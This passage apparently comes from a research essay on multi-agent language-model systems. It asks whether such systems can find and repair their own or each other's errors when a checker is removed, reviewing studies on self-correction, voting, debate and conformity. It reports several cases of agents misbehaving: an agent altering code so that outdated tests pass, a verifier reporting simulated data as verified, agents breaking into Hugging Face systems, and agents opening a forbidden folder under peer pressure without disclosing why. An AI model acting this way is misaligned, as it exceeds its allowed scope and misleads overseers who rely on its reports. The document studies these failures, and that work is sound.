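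*MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied step-by-step checking more widely. At each stage, the group produces several possible continuations, a checker scores them, and the group proceeds with the highest-scoring one. The study tested general language models acting as judges and two kinds of scoring model, and applied the checker either after every agent or after every full round. It covered six existing group designs on mathematics and information-search tasks.

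They found that checking does not consistently improve results. Judges did better than scoring models in most settings, perhaps because the scoring models had not been trained on anything like a group's long and varied records. How often the checker should step in depended on the group's design, and a checker that saw only the current step often did as well as one that saw the whole history. When they sorted competition problems by difficulty, checking mostly helped the group solve more reliably the problems it already solved occasionally, and seldom helped it solve problems it otherwise could not.

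If the checker mainly makes a group's results more consistent, a group that cannot correct itself without the checker should still solve many of the same problems, but less reliably. One trial per problem could easily miss this difference, so an experiment that removes the checker needs repeated runs.

### Detection, extra attempts and reliance

A comparison with and without a checker measures at least two effects together. The checker identifies wrong outputs, but it also makes the group do more work, because a rejected draft gets a second attempt and a scored step needs several candidates. Some of the benefit may come from the second attempt, which a group could make without a checker.

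In one case, Huang and colleagues planted an error in a program that already contained one. Another agent noticed the planted error and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed the original error, which no agent had detected. Such effects help explain why sabotage sometimes raised a group's score, by as much as 12.1 per cent in one system of debating agents.

Generating more answers is of limited use unless something can choose well among them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tests a checker that does this. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a high-school contest, the model's accuracy was 52.0 per cent without a checker, 63.5 per cent with a simple checker choosing among several answers, and 73.3 per cent with the paper's more elaborate checker, which had twice the checking budget. The paper's checker also helped choose actions on agentic tasks, where success rose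 steadily with the number of candidate actions per step. If this checker failed, the model could still produce all the candidates, but a random pick among the mathematics answers would be right only about 52 per cent of the time, so the group would need another way to choose, such as a vote.

A vote does not always help either. When Wang and colleagues also tested voting on their two groups, it lowered one group's average by 0.7 points and raised the other's by 0.5, so extra computation does not explain their checker's whole effect. But they did not give every method the same amount of computation. A better test would compare three versions of the group: one with the checker, one without it, and one without it in which the workers use the checker's share of computation for further attempts. The difference between the first and third versions would measure what the checker's judgement contributes.

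Switching off a checker sometimes frees resources that the workers need. Kim and colleagues gave all their groups the same budget of text to reason with, so every message to or from an orchestrator left less for the task itself. They think this is why groups did badly on PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. If an operator loses a checker but lets the workers use its share of the budget, performance may fall less than an experiment that only removes the checker would suggest.

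Workers might also take less care when their output will be reviewed. If the checker then failed, their careless drafts would go unreviewed, and the new-error rate u would be higher than in a group that never had a checker. None of the experiments above measures this. Barrak's results, if anything, suggest the opposite. GPT-4o's first answers on AGIEval were right about 60 per cent of the time when two more agents were to follow, and 44 per cent when it worked alone. But the planner's role and the structured handover could easily account for the difference.

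Huang and colleagues make a more worrying observation, that many agents do only their assigned task and ignore other problems they know how to fix. The Challenger's success supports this, since changing the workers' instructions was enough to bring out an ability they already had. This isn't carelessness, but it could have a similar effect. When a group has a dedicated checker, its designers have less reason to ask other agents to check, so their ability to do so goes unused when the group needs it.

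An experiment on reliance would give some workers a checker and others none, and would tell half of each group that a checker will review their work. The workers who expect a checker but have none represent a group whose checker has failed silently. If their first drafts are worse than those of workers who know they have no checker, then workers do rely on the checker. This would be easy to address in an announced outage, because the operator could change the instructions when the checker is switched off.

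### Why removal is not addition in reverse

If researchers add an Inspector to a group and then remove it, the group returns to its original state because nothing else has changed. The loss from removing the Inspector therefore equals the gain from adding it. This doesn't hold for a group that people designed, adjusted or trained with the checker in place.

If the orchestrator in one of Kim and colleagues' centralised groups were switched off, for example, nothing would hand out the tasks or assemble the answer. The group might produce nothing at all, which would be a far larger drop than the one from 46.3 to 37.0 per cent success suggested by the comparison with independent groups. An independent group is not equivalent to a centralised group without its orchestrator, because it still has a step that combines the agents' work.

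Removing a checker can also hurt a group less than adding it helped. The Inspector added 31 points when it was the only remedy for a rewritten coder, but a group that had since acquired the Challenger would lose only 4.3 points by removing the Inspector. Removal can instead hurt more than the addition helped, because designers who trust a checker may drop a test that seems redundant or stop asking workers to cite their sources. If the checker then fails, the group is worse off than it was before it had one.

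When researchers remove an agent, they usually also connect the agents on either side of it and delete instructions that refer to it. A real failure changes neither the connections nor the instructions, so the writer in the transport group might wait for a verdict that never comes, or take silence as approval. Wang and colleagues' system, at least, is designed to restart with its checker off if the checker discards so many messages that too little remains to reason with.

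Most of these experiments are also short. Barrak's pipelines answer one multiple-choice question, and Huang and colleagues' groups write one small program at a time. A group that works for weeks on a shared body of documents would keep building on errors that a checker would have caught, but it would also have more time to notice and adapt. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to switch off the checker partway through a long task, change nothing else, and track the share of wrong work afterward.

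## Can a system find its own mistakes?

Premise 2 is that workers cannot reliably find their own errors. Whether this holds depends on what information a worker has. In the transport group, the researcher might reread its note, which gives the fall in injuries as 40 per cent. Somebody might tell it that the note is wrong without giving a reason, which would be a weak external signal. Or somebody might also tell it that the study's figures are 40 and 30 injuries a year, from which it could work out the right answer. A group that loses its checker loses both kinds of rejection, so its workers can only reread their work unless some other signal arrives.

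### Rereading an answer

An early and influential paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), found that the language models of the time could not improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers. This finding applied only to models without outside feedback, and the paper cited studies in which models fixed code after seeing the results of running it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) found that models had trouble finding mistakes but could correct them once they knew where they were. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging a model's answer lowered its performance. If a user challenges right and wrong answers alike, the challenge carries no information, and it may lead the model to abandon a right answer.

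Later findings are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but that models trained to reason at length gain little from it. Some of the methods it tested use outside information, so the gains don't show that rereading alone works. *Reflective Recovery* (2026), summarising other studies, reports that self-correction can lower scores on harder benchmarks.

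Models trained to reason at length often go back over their work before they answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined these reflections in eight models working on mathematics. Over 90 per cent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. These are shares of all reflections, including the many that followed a right answer, so they are a poor guide to how often wrong answers get fixed. A more telling result is that the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they presumably had more errors to find.

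*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning to make sure there was something to correct. On school mathematics, models of the R1 family openly corrected fewer than 6 per cent of the mistakes, yet in 55 to 78 per cent of cases they gave the right final answer with the mistake still uncorrected in their reasoning. Another model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected 42.7 per cent of the mistakes on the same problems and 81.9 per cent on a second set.

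So these models can recover from errors in their own reasoning, at least when the errors were planted. But if one worker recovers without mentioning the error, another worker that reads its reasoning as well as its answer may adopt the error.

### The same mistake in somebody else's text

When a model fails to correct an error, it may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. To separate these cases, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, which the model then continued. Everything else was identical. The blind spot is one minus the ratio of the model's accuracy when the error is in its own answer to its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. For example, if those accuracies are 20 per cent and 80 per cent, the blind spot is 75 per cent.

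Across 14 models not trained to reason at length, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. It appeared even on questions as simple as one plus one, so ignorance cannot explain it. In reasoning models it was small and sometimes negative, meaning the model corrected its own errors slightly more often than the user's.

The model Qwen3-32B can run with or without extended reasoning, which allows a clean comparison. It reached the right answer after 4.5 per cent of the errors planted in its own text with reasoning off, and after 89.4 per cent with reasoning on. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the figure with reasoning off to 79.3 per cent, so the model evidently already had most of the knowledge it needed.

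Tsui attributes the blind spot to the example answers used to train ordinary chat models, which hardly ever contain a mistake followed by a correction. When Tsui trained one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning also improves self-correction. Premise 2 therefore fits older and simpler models better than it fits current reasoning models.

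Natural errors are much harder to catch than planted ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The models had the knowledge to catch these errors but had missed them in their own work. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, in which case changing the training style or prompt would not help.

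### Twenty requests with nobody checking

Most of these tests end after one answer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests what happens when a system keeps building on errors it hasn't found. It uses 280 chains of 20 programming requests, assembled from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. For each request, a coding agent receives a written specification, changes the code, runs any tests it chooses and submits the code when it judges the work finished. Hidden tests written by the project's developers then grade the code, but the agent never sees the test results.

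Every request opens a new conversation, so the agent has no memory of earlier requests and starts with the code as the last conversation left it. A chain is therefore like 20 copies of the same agent working in turn, with only the code passed between them. The ten models tested include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the results apply to current systems.

The agents completed 95 per cent of requests when they handled each one separately, starting from code known to work. When the requests came in chains, the agents left the whole project passing its tests at the end of only 51 per cent of chains. In 39 per cent of chains, no request failed and no passing test began to fail along the way.

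Most of the fall from 95 to 51 per cent is ordinary compounding. A 95 per cent success rate on each of 20 requests compounds to 36 per cent, and the agents did better than that because they repaired some of their failures before the end. The 95 per cent probably overstates the agents' reliability, because it was measured at points in a project where the same agent had, with retries, got every earlier request right.

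A third figure, that agents completed 66 to 84 per cent of the requests within chains, measures something different from the first two. The grader counts a request as completed only if tests left failing by earlier requests now pass too, so one unrepaired error can make every later request count as incomplete. New failures occurred at only 8.6 per cent of requests.

Cuadron and Gupta provide better evidence that errors lead to more errors. Using three models, they gave an agent the same request twice, once on the developers' working code and once on the agent's own code, which contained an undetected error. They counted only failures of the tests for the new request.

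| Model | Failed on working code | Failed on code with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14% | 29% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 25% |

The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be chance, but the other two differences are clear. So agents make new errors at a higher rate once some of the work is wrong. When the agents built on their own code after it had passed the hidden tests, they did only about one percentage point worse than on the developers' code, so low-quality code does not explain this.

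### What the agents repaired unprompted

Nobody told the agents about their failures, but between 8 and 30 per cent of newly failing tests, depending on the model, passed after the next request. Over whole chains, 27 per cent of failed tests eventually passed again, usually within one or two requests. For Claude Opus 5 the first measure is higher than the second, so the two must be based on somewhat different counts of tests. Of the 1,697 chains in which something broke, 360 ended with no failing tests.

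This refutes the strong reading, even if some of the repairs were luck, as when an agent rewrites a faulty function for another reason.

Unprompted repair can also do damage. In one case, Claude Fable 5 was asked only to add a function to a small Python library. When the agent ran the library's tests, two failed because they still required a colon that an earlier request had ruled out. The agent put the colon back so that the visible tests would pass, which broke work done correctly in earlier conversations. The tests broken by this change passed again after three more requests.

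The choice of unit determines whether the results support the weak reading, under which more than half of the work ends up wrong. After 20 requests, 49 per cent of projects had something failing. The average over the whole chain was 27 per cent, so the share had grown and might well have passed half in a longer chain. But only about 3 per cent of all tests were failing at the end. The project is usually the more sensible unit for software, because one failing test can make a program unusable. For a transport briefing with one misspelt name among 50 correct facts, it would make more sense to count individual facts.

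### A bare rejection and an informative one

Cuadron and Gupta then added a minimal external signal. After each failed request except the last, they told the agent that verification had failed, without saying why, and gave it one round to repair the work. The share of newly failing tests that passed after the next request rose from 8–30 per cent to 28–60 per cent. The average share of chains completed rose from 51 to 59 per cent, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points for individual models. For three of the ten models, the gain was small enough to be chance.

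The repair rounds also increased the share of chains in which a passing test began to fail at some point. It rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, from about 35 to 41 per cent on average. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent has to work out again what the code does before fixing it.

The paper is less clear about how often an agent can repair a whole error after a bare rejection. Its introduction gives a range of a tenth to a third, while a later section gives a third to a half. The detailed results show that the rate depends on whether the agent still has the conversation in which it wrote the code.

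| | Rejected without a reason | Told which tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 29–45% (five models) | 46–47% (two models) |
| New conversation | 13–17% (two models) | 27–45% (six models) |

These repair rates are lower than the 28 to 60 per cent above because an error counts as repaired only when every test it affects passes. The bottom row also includes old failures that the agent had already tried and failed to fix, so it probably understates the chance of repairing a new one.

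In like-for-like comparisons, models repaired far more errors when told which tests had failed. In a new conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5 per cent of errors with this information and 16.8 per cent without it. Four rounds of rejections that didn't name the tests raised the latter figure to only 28.8 per cent. In the original conversation, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 needed about three such rejections to match the effect of naming the tests once, and more than 40 per cent of the errors remained after eight.

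*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes the 2023 result on reasoning as a failure to repair without "sufficiently informative external signals". These experiments suggest that correctly telling an agent it is wrong, without saying why, is informative enough to help, though giving a reason helps much more. The agent received this message only after real failures, so it gave some indication of where to look, unlike an "Are you sure?" sent whether or not the answer was right.

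To test how much it matters whether a rejection is correct, Cuadron and Gupta also rejected some correct submissions at random. When the agents kept their conversation, they broke correct work in fewer than 2 per cent of these false alarms. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting one in two removed most of the gain. When agents started new conversations, they broke working code in 3.5 to 11.4 per cent of false alarms.

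Cuadron and Gupta showed that a new conversation without any message does not help by itself, but they did not give agents an extra round with a neutral request to look again. Part of the gain from 51 to 59 per cent may therefore come from the second attempt rather than the signal.

### Reviewing finished code

If agents could recognise their own faulty code, they could reject it themselves. The BOBA study tested this with 109 pairs of programs from each of the ten models. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect attempt by the same model at the same request. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 programs without knowing which model had written each one, and could write and run tests before deciding.

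The reviewers judged programs correctly about 53 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Seven accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct programs but still accepted 40 to 55 per cent of the wrong ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong program and accepted the right one in only 19 per cent of pairs.

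The three strict reviewers were more lenient with code they had written. They accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong programs, compared with 37 to 52 per cent of other models', and were also less likely to reject their own correct programs. The code carried no label, so a label cannot have caused this. A more likely explanation is that a reviewer reads the specification the same way it did when writing the code, and so accepts code based on the same misreading.

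Some of the programs counted as wrong may have been acceptable. A language model re-examined the doubtful cases among the 4,787 failures in the main experiment and attributed 795 failures, 17 per cent of the total, to tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. Even if 17 per cent of the programs counted as wrong were acceptable, a perfect reviewer would still have scored about 91 per cent, so faulty tests cannot explain a score of 53 per cent.

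Other limits matter more for how widely the result applies. All the projects were in Python, and many were small. Language models wrote the specifications, and no human has yet checked them. The reviewers saw only the finished program, and might have done better with a record of how the agent produced it or with a user to ask.

A reviewer this poor can still be useful if the worker seldom spoils correct work. In the same conversation, GPT-6 Astra repaired 45 per cent of real errors after a bare rejection and broke 1.7 per cent of correct submissions after a false one. As a reviewer, Astra flagged about 60 per cent of wrong programs and 58 per cent of correct ones. At these rates, review reduces errors if more than about 3.5 per cent of programs are wrong. Astra introduced new failures at about 8 per cent of requests, so the reviewer should reduce errors, though it would also prompt a great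 many unnecessary repairs.

In a new conversation, by contrast, review would do more harm than good. GPT-6.1 Sol, an equally indiscriminate reviewer, repaired about 13 per cent of errors there and broke about 4 per cent of correct submissions. At those rates, review would break even only if about 25 per cent of submissions contained errors, but the model introduced new failures in only 9 per cent of requests. Even if it repaired twice as many errors, its reviews would still do more harm than good. These are rough estimates, because they combine rates from separate experiments.

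### Can an agent bring its own tests?

A defender of unchecked agents could reply that a coding agent doesn't have to rely on rereading its work, because it can get an external signal by running tests. An agent with good tests would therefore still have part of a checker even if the operator switched off a separate reviewer.

The agents in BOBA ran tests before 97 per cent of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3 per cent compared with 8.6 per cent). Many of the runs included tests the agent had written itself, and an agent that misreads a specification is likely to repeat the mistake in its tests. When four models wrote tests from the specification alone, the developers' correct program passed the full set only 30 to 56 per cent of the time.

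Better tests did help. In one variant, Cuadron and Gupta gave the agents access to the developers' tests for earlier requests. For the two models with clean results, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points from roughly 94 per cent, which probably removed more than half of the remaining failures. Part of the gain came from names and conventions that the tests revealed rather than from checking.

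The reply is therefore right about good tests, but we cannot count on agents to write them. A group that loses its checker still has the tests the developers wrote and left with the code, but it loses any that the checker ran privately, as the hidden grader did here.

Agents also need to act on the tests they have. In a sample of 300 faulty submissions from earlier runs, at least 43 failed a test in grading that had also failed when the agent last saw its result. A rule blocking any submission with a failing test would have stopped these without a separate reviewer. But the same rule would have pushed an agent towards restoring the unwanted colon, because the outdated tests were failing too.

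## Can the remaining systems correct one another?

Premise 3 is that workers cannot reliably find one another's errors. Another worker may be better placed to catch a mistake than the one that made it, since Tsui's tests with planted errors found that models without extended reasoning correct text they didn't write far more often than their own. But the other worker may also be wrong, and workers that read one another's answers can spread a mistake as well as remove it.

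### Voting, exchanging reasons and debating

Suppose the transport office runs three researchers instead of one, and asks each of them how far serious injuries fell.

The simplest way to combine their work is a vote. Each researcher reads the study and reports a figure without seeing the others', and a program adopts the most common one. If two report 25 per cent and one reports 40, the program discards the 40, even though nobody has noticed what was wrong with it.

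The researchers can also each answer alone, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. After a set number of rounds, a program takes a vote. Most papers call this multi-agent debate, although the agents don't have to take opposing sides.

In a debate before a judge, one agent defends 40 per cent, another argues against it, and a third, the judge, reads both arguments and either settles the question or orders another round. The judge is a checker in the sense used here, so a group that has lost its only checker can debate this way only if another agent takes over as judge.

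Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, ran groups of three agents on mathematics, general questions and code, and had a language model label the contents of each message. In debates before a judge, 30 to 44 per cent of messages included a check of whether an argument or answer was correct. When agents shared their answers and revised them, the figure was below 10 per cent, and usually about 1 per cent or less, so agents may read one another's work without checking it.

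All of these methods need at least two agents to consider the same question. A group that divides up a task, as the original transport group did, often has only one agent per question. The writer in that group never opened the study, so it has no independent figure to vote for. An operator who loses a checker could pay for extra researchers, but the group doesn't start with them.

### When a majority beats its members

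The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that the voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, that each is right with the same probability, and that they err independently, so one voter's mistake on a question doesn't make another voter more or less likely to get it wrong. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than one voter.

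For example, if three voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right 34.3 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time. With five voters, the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time in the first case and 31.7 per cent in the second.

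The independence condition is hard to meet. If three voters with 70 per cent accuracy always make the same errors, their majority vote is right 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single voter. With three copies of one such language model reading the same study, the vote's accuracy is probably between 70 per cent and the 78.4 per cent expected of independent voters, depending on how many errors the copies share.

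With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If each voter gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 per cent of the time, three voters who break ties at random pick the right one 44.8 per cent of the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a vote among independent agents becomes reliable as the group grows if the right answer is more likely than any other. Voting works well for random slips, which produce many different wrong figures. It fails if the study contains a misleading sentence that leads most researchers to the same wrong figure.

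### Why exchange may add nothing to a vote

Choi and colleagues also used a simple model of an agent to work out what exchanging answers adds to a vote. The agent has points for each possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is proportional to that answer's points. After every round, it adds one point to an answer for each time it saw that answer, counting its own response.

Suppose five agents each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60 per cent of the time. On average, three of the five give the right answer. Each agent then holds an average of six points out of ten for the right answer, which is still 60 per cent. If all five happen to be right, the share rises to 80 per cent, and if only one is right it falls to 40, but the good and bad rounds cancel out. In general, if an agent holds a of its A points for the right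 answer and sees N answers, each right with probability a/A, its expected share afterwards is

(a + N × a/A) / (A + N) = a/A

This process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. Under this model, more rounds don't make an agent more likely to be right on average.

The group's vote may even get worse after the agents exchange answers. In the example, each of the five agents is right 60 per cent of the time both before and after one round of exchange, but the accuracy of their vote falls from 68.3 to 66.7 per cent. The agents have all read the same answers, so they now tend to be wrong at the same time.

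The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agents an agent listens to are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, which is true of identical agents that all read one another. The second, more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If an agent could tell a good argument from a bad one, it would give extra weight to the right answer and the cancelling would stop. The exchange could then help, but the theorem does not establish whether real agents can judge arguments this way.

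Choi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the small models they tested had little ability to correct one another. Across seven benchmarks, a single agent built on a Qwen model averaged 72.1 per cent accuracy, while five such agents averaged 76.9 per cent with a vote and 73.8 per cent with the best form of exchange. With a Llama model, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 per cent. Extra rounds of exchange mostly lowered the averages. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81 per cent of the time and a vote was right 99 per cent of the time, but after five rounds in which every agent read every other agent's answers, accuracy fell to 67 per cent. Exchange did better than voting on some benchmarks, including common-sense questions, where the Qwen agents scored up to 85.7 per cent with exchange and 83.0 per cent with a vote.

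In one variant, the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer. With five rounds of exchange, this raised Qwen's average from about 71 to 83 per cent. Real groups have no answer key, so the researchers also tried using the majority's answer in its place. This improved the results of exchange, but on average they were still slightly worse than those of a simple vote.

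### What an exchange needs in order to help

Several replies from 2026 keep this model but add something that favours the right answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent states how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 10, and the others give more weight to surer answers. If surer answers are more often right, the right answer's expected share of points rises. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) makes a similar argument for training agents to criticise what they read.

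Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state and use confidence, and began each exchange with the five most varied of ten answers. On school mathematics, their Qwen agents scored 84.7 per cent with ordinary exchange, 90.8 with a vote and 93.2 with both changes. On a broad exam, they scored 72.7, 76.4 and 76.9. The improvement over a vote is small, and part of it may come from generating ten answers instead of five.

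Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the counting assumption more directly in *When Debate Helps*. They showed an agent another agent's reasoning with every stated answer removed. Correct reasoning moved the agent towards the right answer more than equally long wrong reasoning did, for both small models and both question sets they tried. An agent that only counted answers would have responded to both kinds of reasoning in the same way.

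Their account of when exchange beats a vote resembles the calculation of a checker's net repair. Exchange does better on a question when the agents adopt a right answer that only a minority gave at first, or find one that nobody gave. It does worse when the vote was right and the agents switch to a wrong answer. In one test with four agents and 300 questions, at least one agent was right at the start on 84.0 per cent of questions, but a vote was right on 72.3 per cent. After five rounds of exchange, the agents had adopted some of the right minority answers, and the vote was right on 76.3 per cent. They had also abandoned others, so the share of questions on which at least one agent was right had fallen to 76.3 per cent.

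Zhao and colleagues estimate that talking to one another improved the agents' results by about 2 percentage points across several groups and benchmarks. They applied the same final selection step before and after the agents talked, so the gain does not come from a better way of counting the votes.

### Agreement as weak evidence

Agents that disagreed can come to agree without having found the truth. Reid and colleagues warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently and so reach a false consensus. To measure this bias, researchers have to separate the influence of peers from the changes an agent would have made anyway.

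*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five GPT-4o agents on 1,040 exam questions on which they disagreed. Each agent answered again under three conditions: asked to reconsider alone, shown the others' answers, or shown their answers and reasons. The agents changed 37 per cent of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Agents that had kept their answer in that condition switched to a peer's answer 29.3 per cent of the time when they saw what the others had said. This conformity slightly increased the number of right answers: of the 960 switches, 349 turned a wrong answer into the right one, 295 did the reverse, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

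Whether seeing peers' answers helps an agent depends heavily on how many of those peers are right. In a further test, Hao and colleagues chose the answers that four peers appeared to give. The agent answered correctly 5.6 per cent of the time when no peer was right, 14.0 per cent when one was, 61.2 per cent when two were and 89.2 per cent when three were. A single peer with the right answer seldom prevailed against three that shared a wrong one. A checker that can block a draft avoids this problem because it doesn't need to persuade the others.

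The reasons helped individual agents more than they helped the group. On the disputed questions, agents were right 42.2 per cent of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9 per cent after reading their peers' reasons. But over all 4,900 questions in the study, the group's vote was right 77.35 per cent of the time with or without the reasons, which corrected 107 votes and made 107 others wrong. Using the reasons also required 57 per cent more text.

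*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found something similar with teams of ten identical small agents. Exchange between agents was never more accurate than having each agent revise its answer alone, and it used two to three times as much text. In the worst cases, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5 per cent of the time, and on nearly a third of the problems, groups failed to select a right answer that one of their members had produced. Agents conformed at a high rate even when each could see only two others.

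An AI agent's peers also influence its conduct. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one message, an agent gave its peers' conduct as a reason to continue, even though it had recognised that this was outside its scope. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Laurmaa of Check Point, quotes the message and describes a controlled test of the same kind of influence. Check Point sells security controls for AI agents, so it has an interest in the result.

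The test agent needed a file from a folder that its instructions told it not to open. When its teammates all kept to the rule, it opened the folder in 44 per cent of runs. When eight teammates first promised to obey and then reported that they had opened the folder, it did so in 98 per cent. When teammates instead argued for breaking the rule, violations fell from 33 per cent to between 9 and 17 per cent. In more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's change of mind, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason, so its log alone would not have shown what had influenced it.

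### When another model's reasons help

The gains can be much larger when the agents are different models with different weaknesses. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions separately, then read each other's reasoning and answered again.

| Subject | Model | Right at first | Right after exchange | Repaired | Spoiled |
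|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Phi-3 | 60.3% | 93.1% | 20 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | Gemma 2 | 87.9% | 93.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Machine learning | Phi-3 | 94.5% | 98.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Machine learning | Gemma 2 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4 | 2 |
| Networking | Phi-3 | 83.7% | 91.8% | 11 | 3 |
| Networking | Gemma 2 | 90.8% | 89.8% | 5 | 6 |

Phi-3's 33-point rise in cybersecurity is the most impressive result, but Phi-3 could have gained 28 of those points without any exchange of reasons, by copying Gemma's answers. Gemma was already right on 87.9 per cent of the questions, so the difference between 87.9 and 93.1 per cent is a better measure of what exchange adds. The counts imply that there were only 58 cybersecurity questions, which makes this a difference of three questions. In networking, where there were 98 questions, Gemma's score fell by one question.

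Across all three subjects, the exchange corrected 37 of Phi-3's wrong answers and made 6 of its right answers wrong. For Gemma, the stronger model, it corrected 14 and made 10 wrong. A weaker model has more errors to correct and a stronger peer to help correct them. The best model in a group gets less help from its peers, so a checker may be hardest to replace for that model's errors.

Sakib and Das also added a third model as a judge, which read both revised answers and the original reasoning. The judge scored 94.8 per cent in cybersecurity, one question better than either set of revised answers. In networking it scored 88.8 per cent, worse than both sets and worse than Gemma alone.

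All three models are small and date from 2024, and current ones might be better at using good reasons and rejecting bad ones. The study also has no condition in which a model reconsiders its answer alone. Hao and colleagues found that more than a third of disputed answers changed when models did this, so it would be wrong to credit the peer with every repair in the table.

### What happened in 95 failed runs

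An agent answering an exam question has all the information it needs from the start. In longer tasks, evidence against an error may appear many steps after the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces the main error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs involved answering research questions, and 88 of them came from just two of the systems.

In 68 runs (72 per cent), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed. In 60 of those (88 per cent), an agent received the evidence but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

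In 29 runs (31 per cent), an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong. The agent that made the error, or the orchestrator above it, raised 17 of these flags, a tool or verifier raised 9, and another agent raised only 3. In another 14 runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by asking others to verify a claim, but nobody followed it up.

Groups responded to the error in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

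These figures come from a sample that contains only failures, so they support premise 3 less strongly than they appear to. If a peer notices an error and the group repairs it, the run will probably succeed and be left out of the sample. Suppose 1,000 runs each contain one error and peers repair 900 of those errors. In the other 100 runs, the group would still appear to ignore evidence and never repair anything. The study therefore helps explain how peer correction fails but cannot show how often it fails.

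The agents repaired some errors even in these runs. In 11 of the runs, the study placed the origin of the failure later than the step human annotators had marked as decisive. In most of the 11, the agents had made a real error at the earlier step and repaired it, and a different error then caused the failure.

A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and no human has yet checked a sample of it. Deciding whether an agent "acknowledged" evidence or merely received it takes some judgement, so the split between 41 and 19 is less certain than the total. Some groups also had little chance to respond. In 16 of the 29 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software submitted an answer that no agent had written.

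### Seeing, saying and acting

Peer correction can fail because no peer detects the error, because a peer detects it but does not report it, or because the group does not act on the warning. Premise 3 covers only the first of these, a failure to find errors. The other two failures can occur even when the group's members find errors easily.

If no peer sees the error, the group needs better information or a different kind of worker. In Hao and colleagues' study, agents reconsidering alone sometimes kept a wrong answer, and in nearly half of those cases no peer had the right answer either. The writer in the transport group is in this position because it has only the researcher's note. Telling it to be more critical might make it ask for the study, but it could not find the 25 per cent figure through discussion alone.

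If a peer notices the error but does not report it, new instructions may fix the problem, as they did with Huang and colleagues' Challenger. But transcripts seldom show which of the two failures occurred. In the 41 runs where agents never mentioned the evidence, they may have missed its significance or noticed it and left it out.

If the group doesn't act on warnings, more capable peers would not help much. The group needs a rule that somebody must answer a warning before work continues, like the binding verdicts that Afoud and Wu require of a checker. The answer must also correct the belief that caused the error and everything built on it, since a new plan based on the same belief will probably fail again.

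An error is repaired only if peers see it, they report it and the group acts on the report, so the three rates multiply. If peers see half of the errors in a given step and report half of those, and the group repairs half of the reported errors, the repair rate is 12.5 per cent. With the 5 per cent new-error rate from the earlier model, the share of wrong work would settle at 29 per cent. That is below the one half that the weak reading requires, but too high for most uses. If peers reported every error they saw and nothing else changed, the share would settle at 17 per cent.

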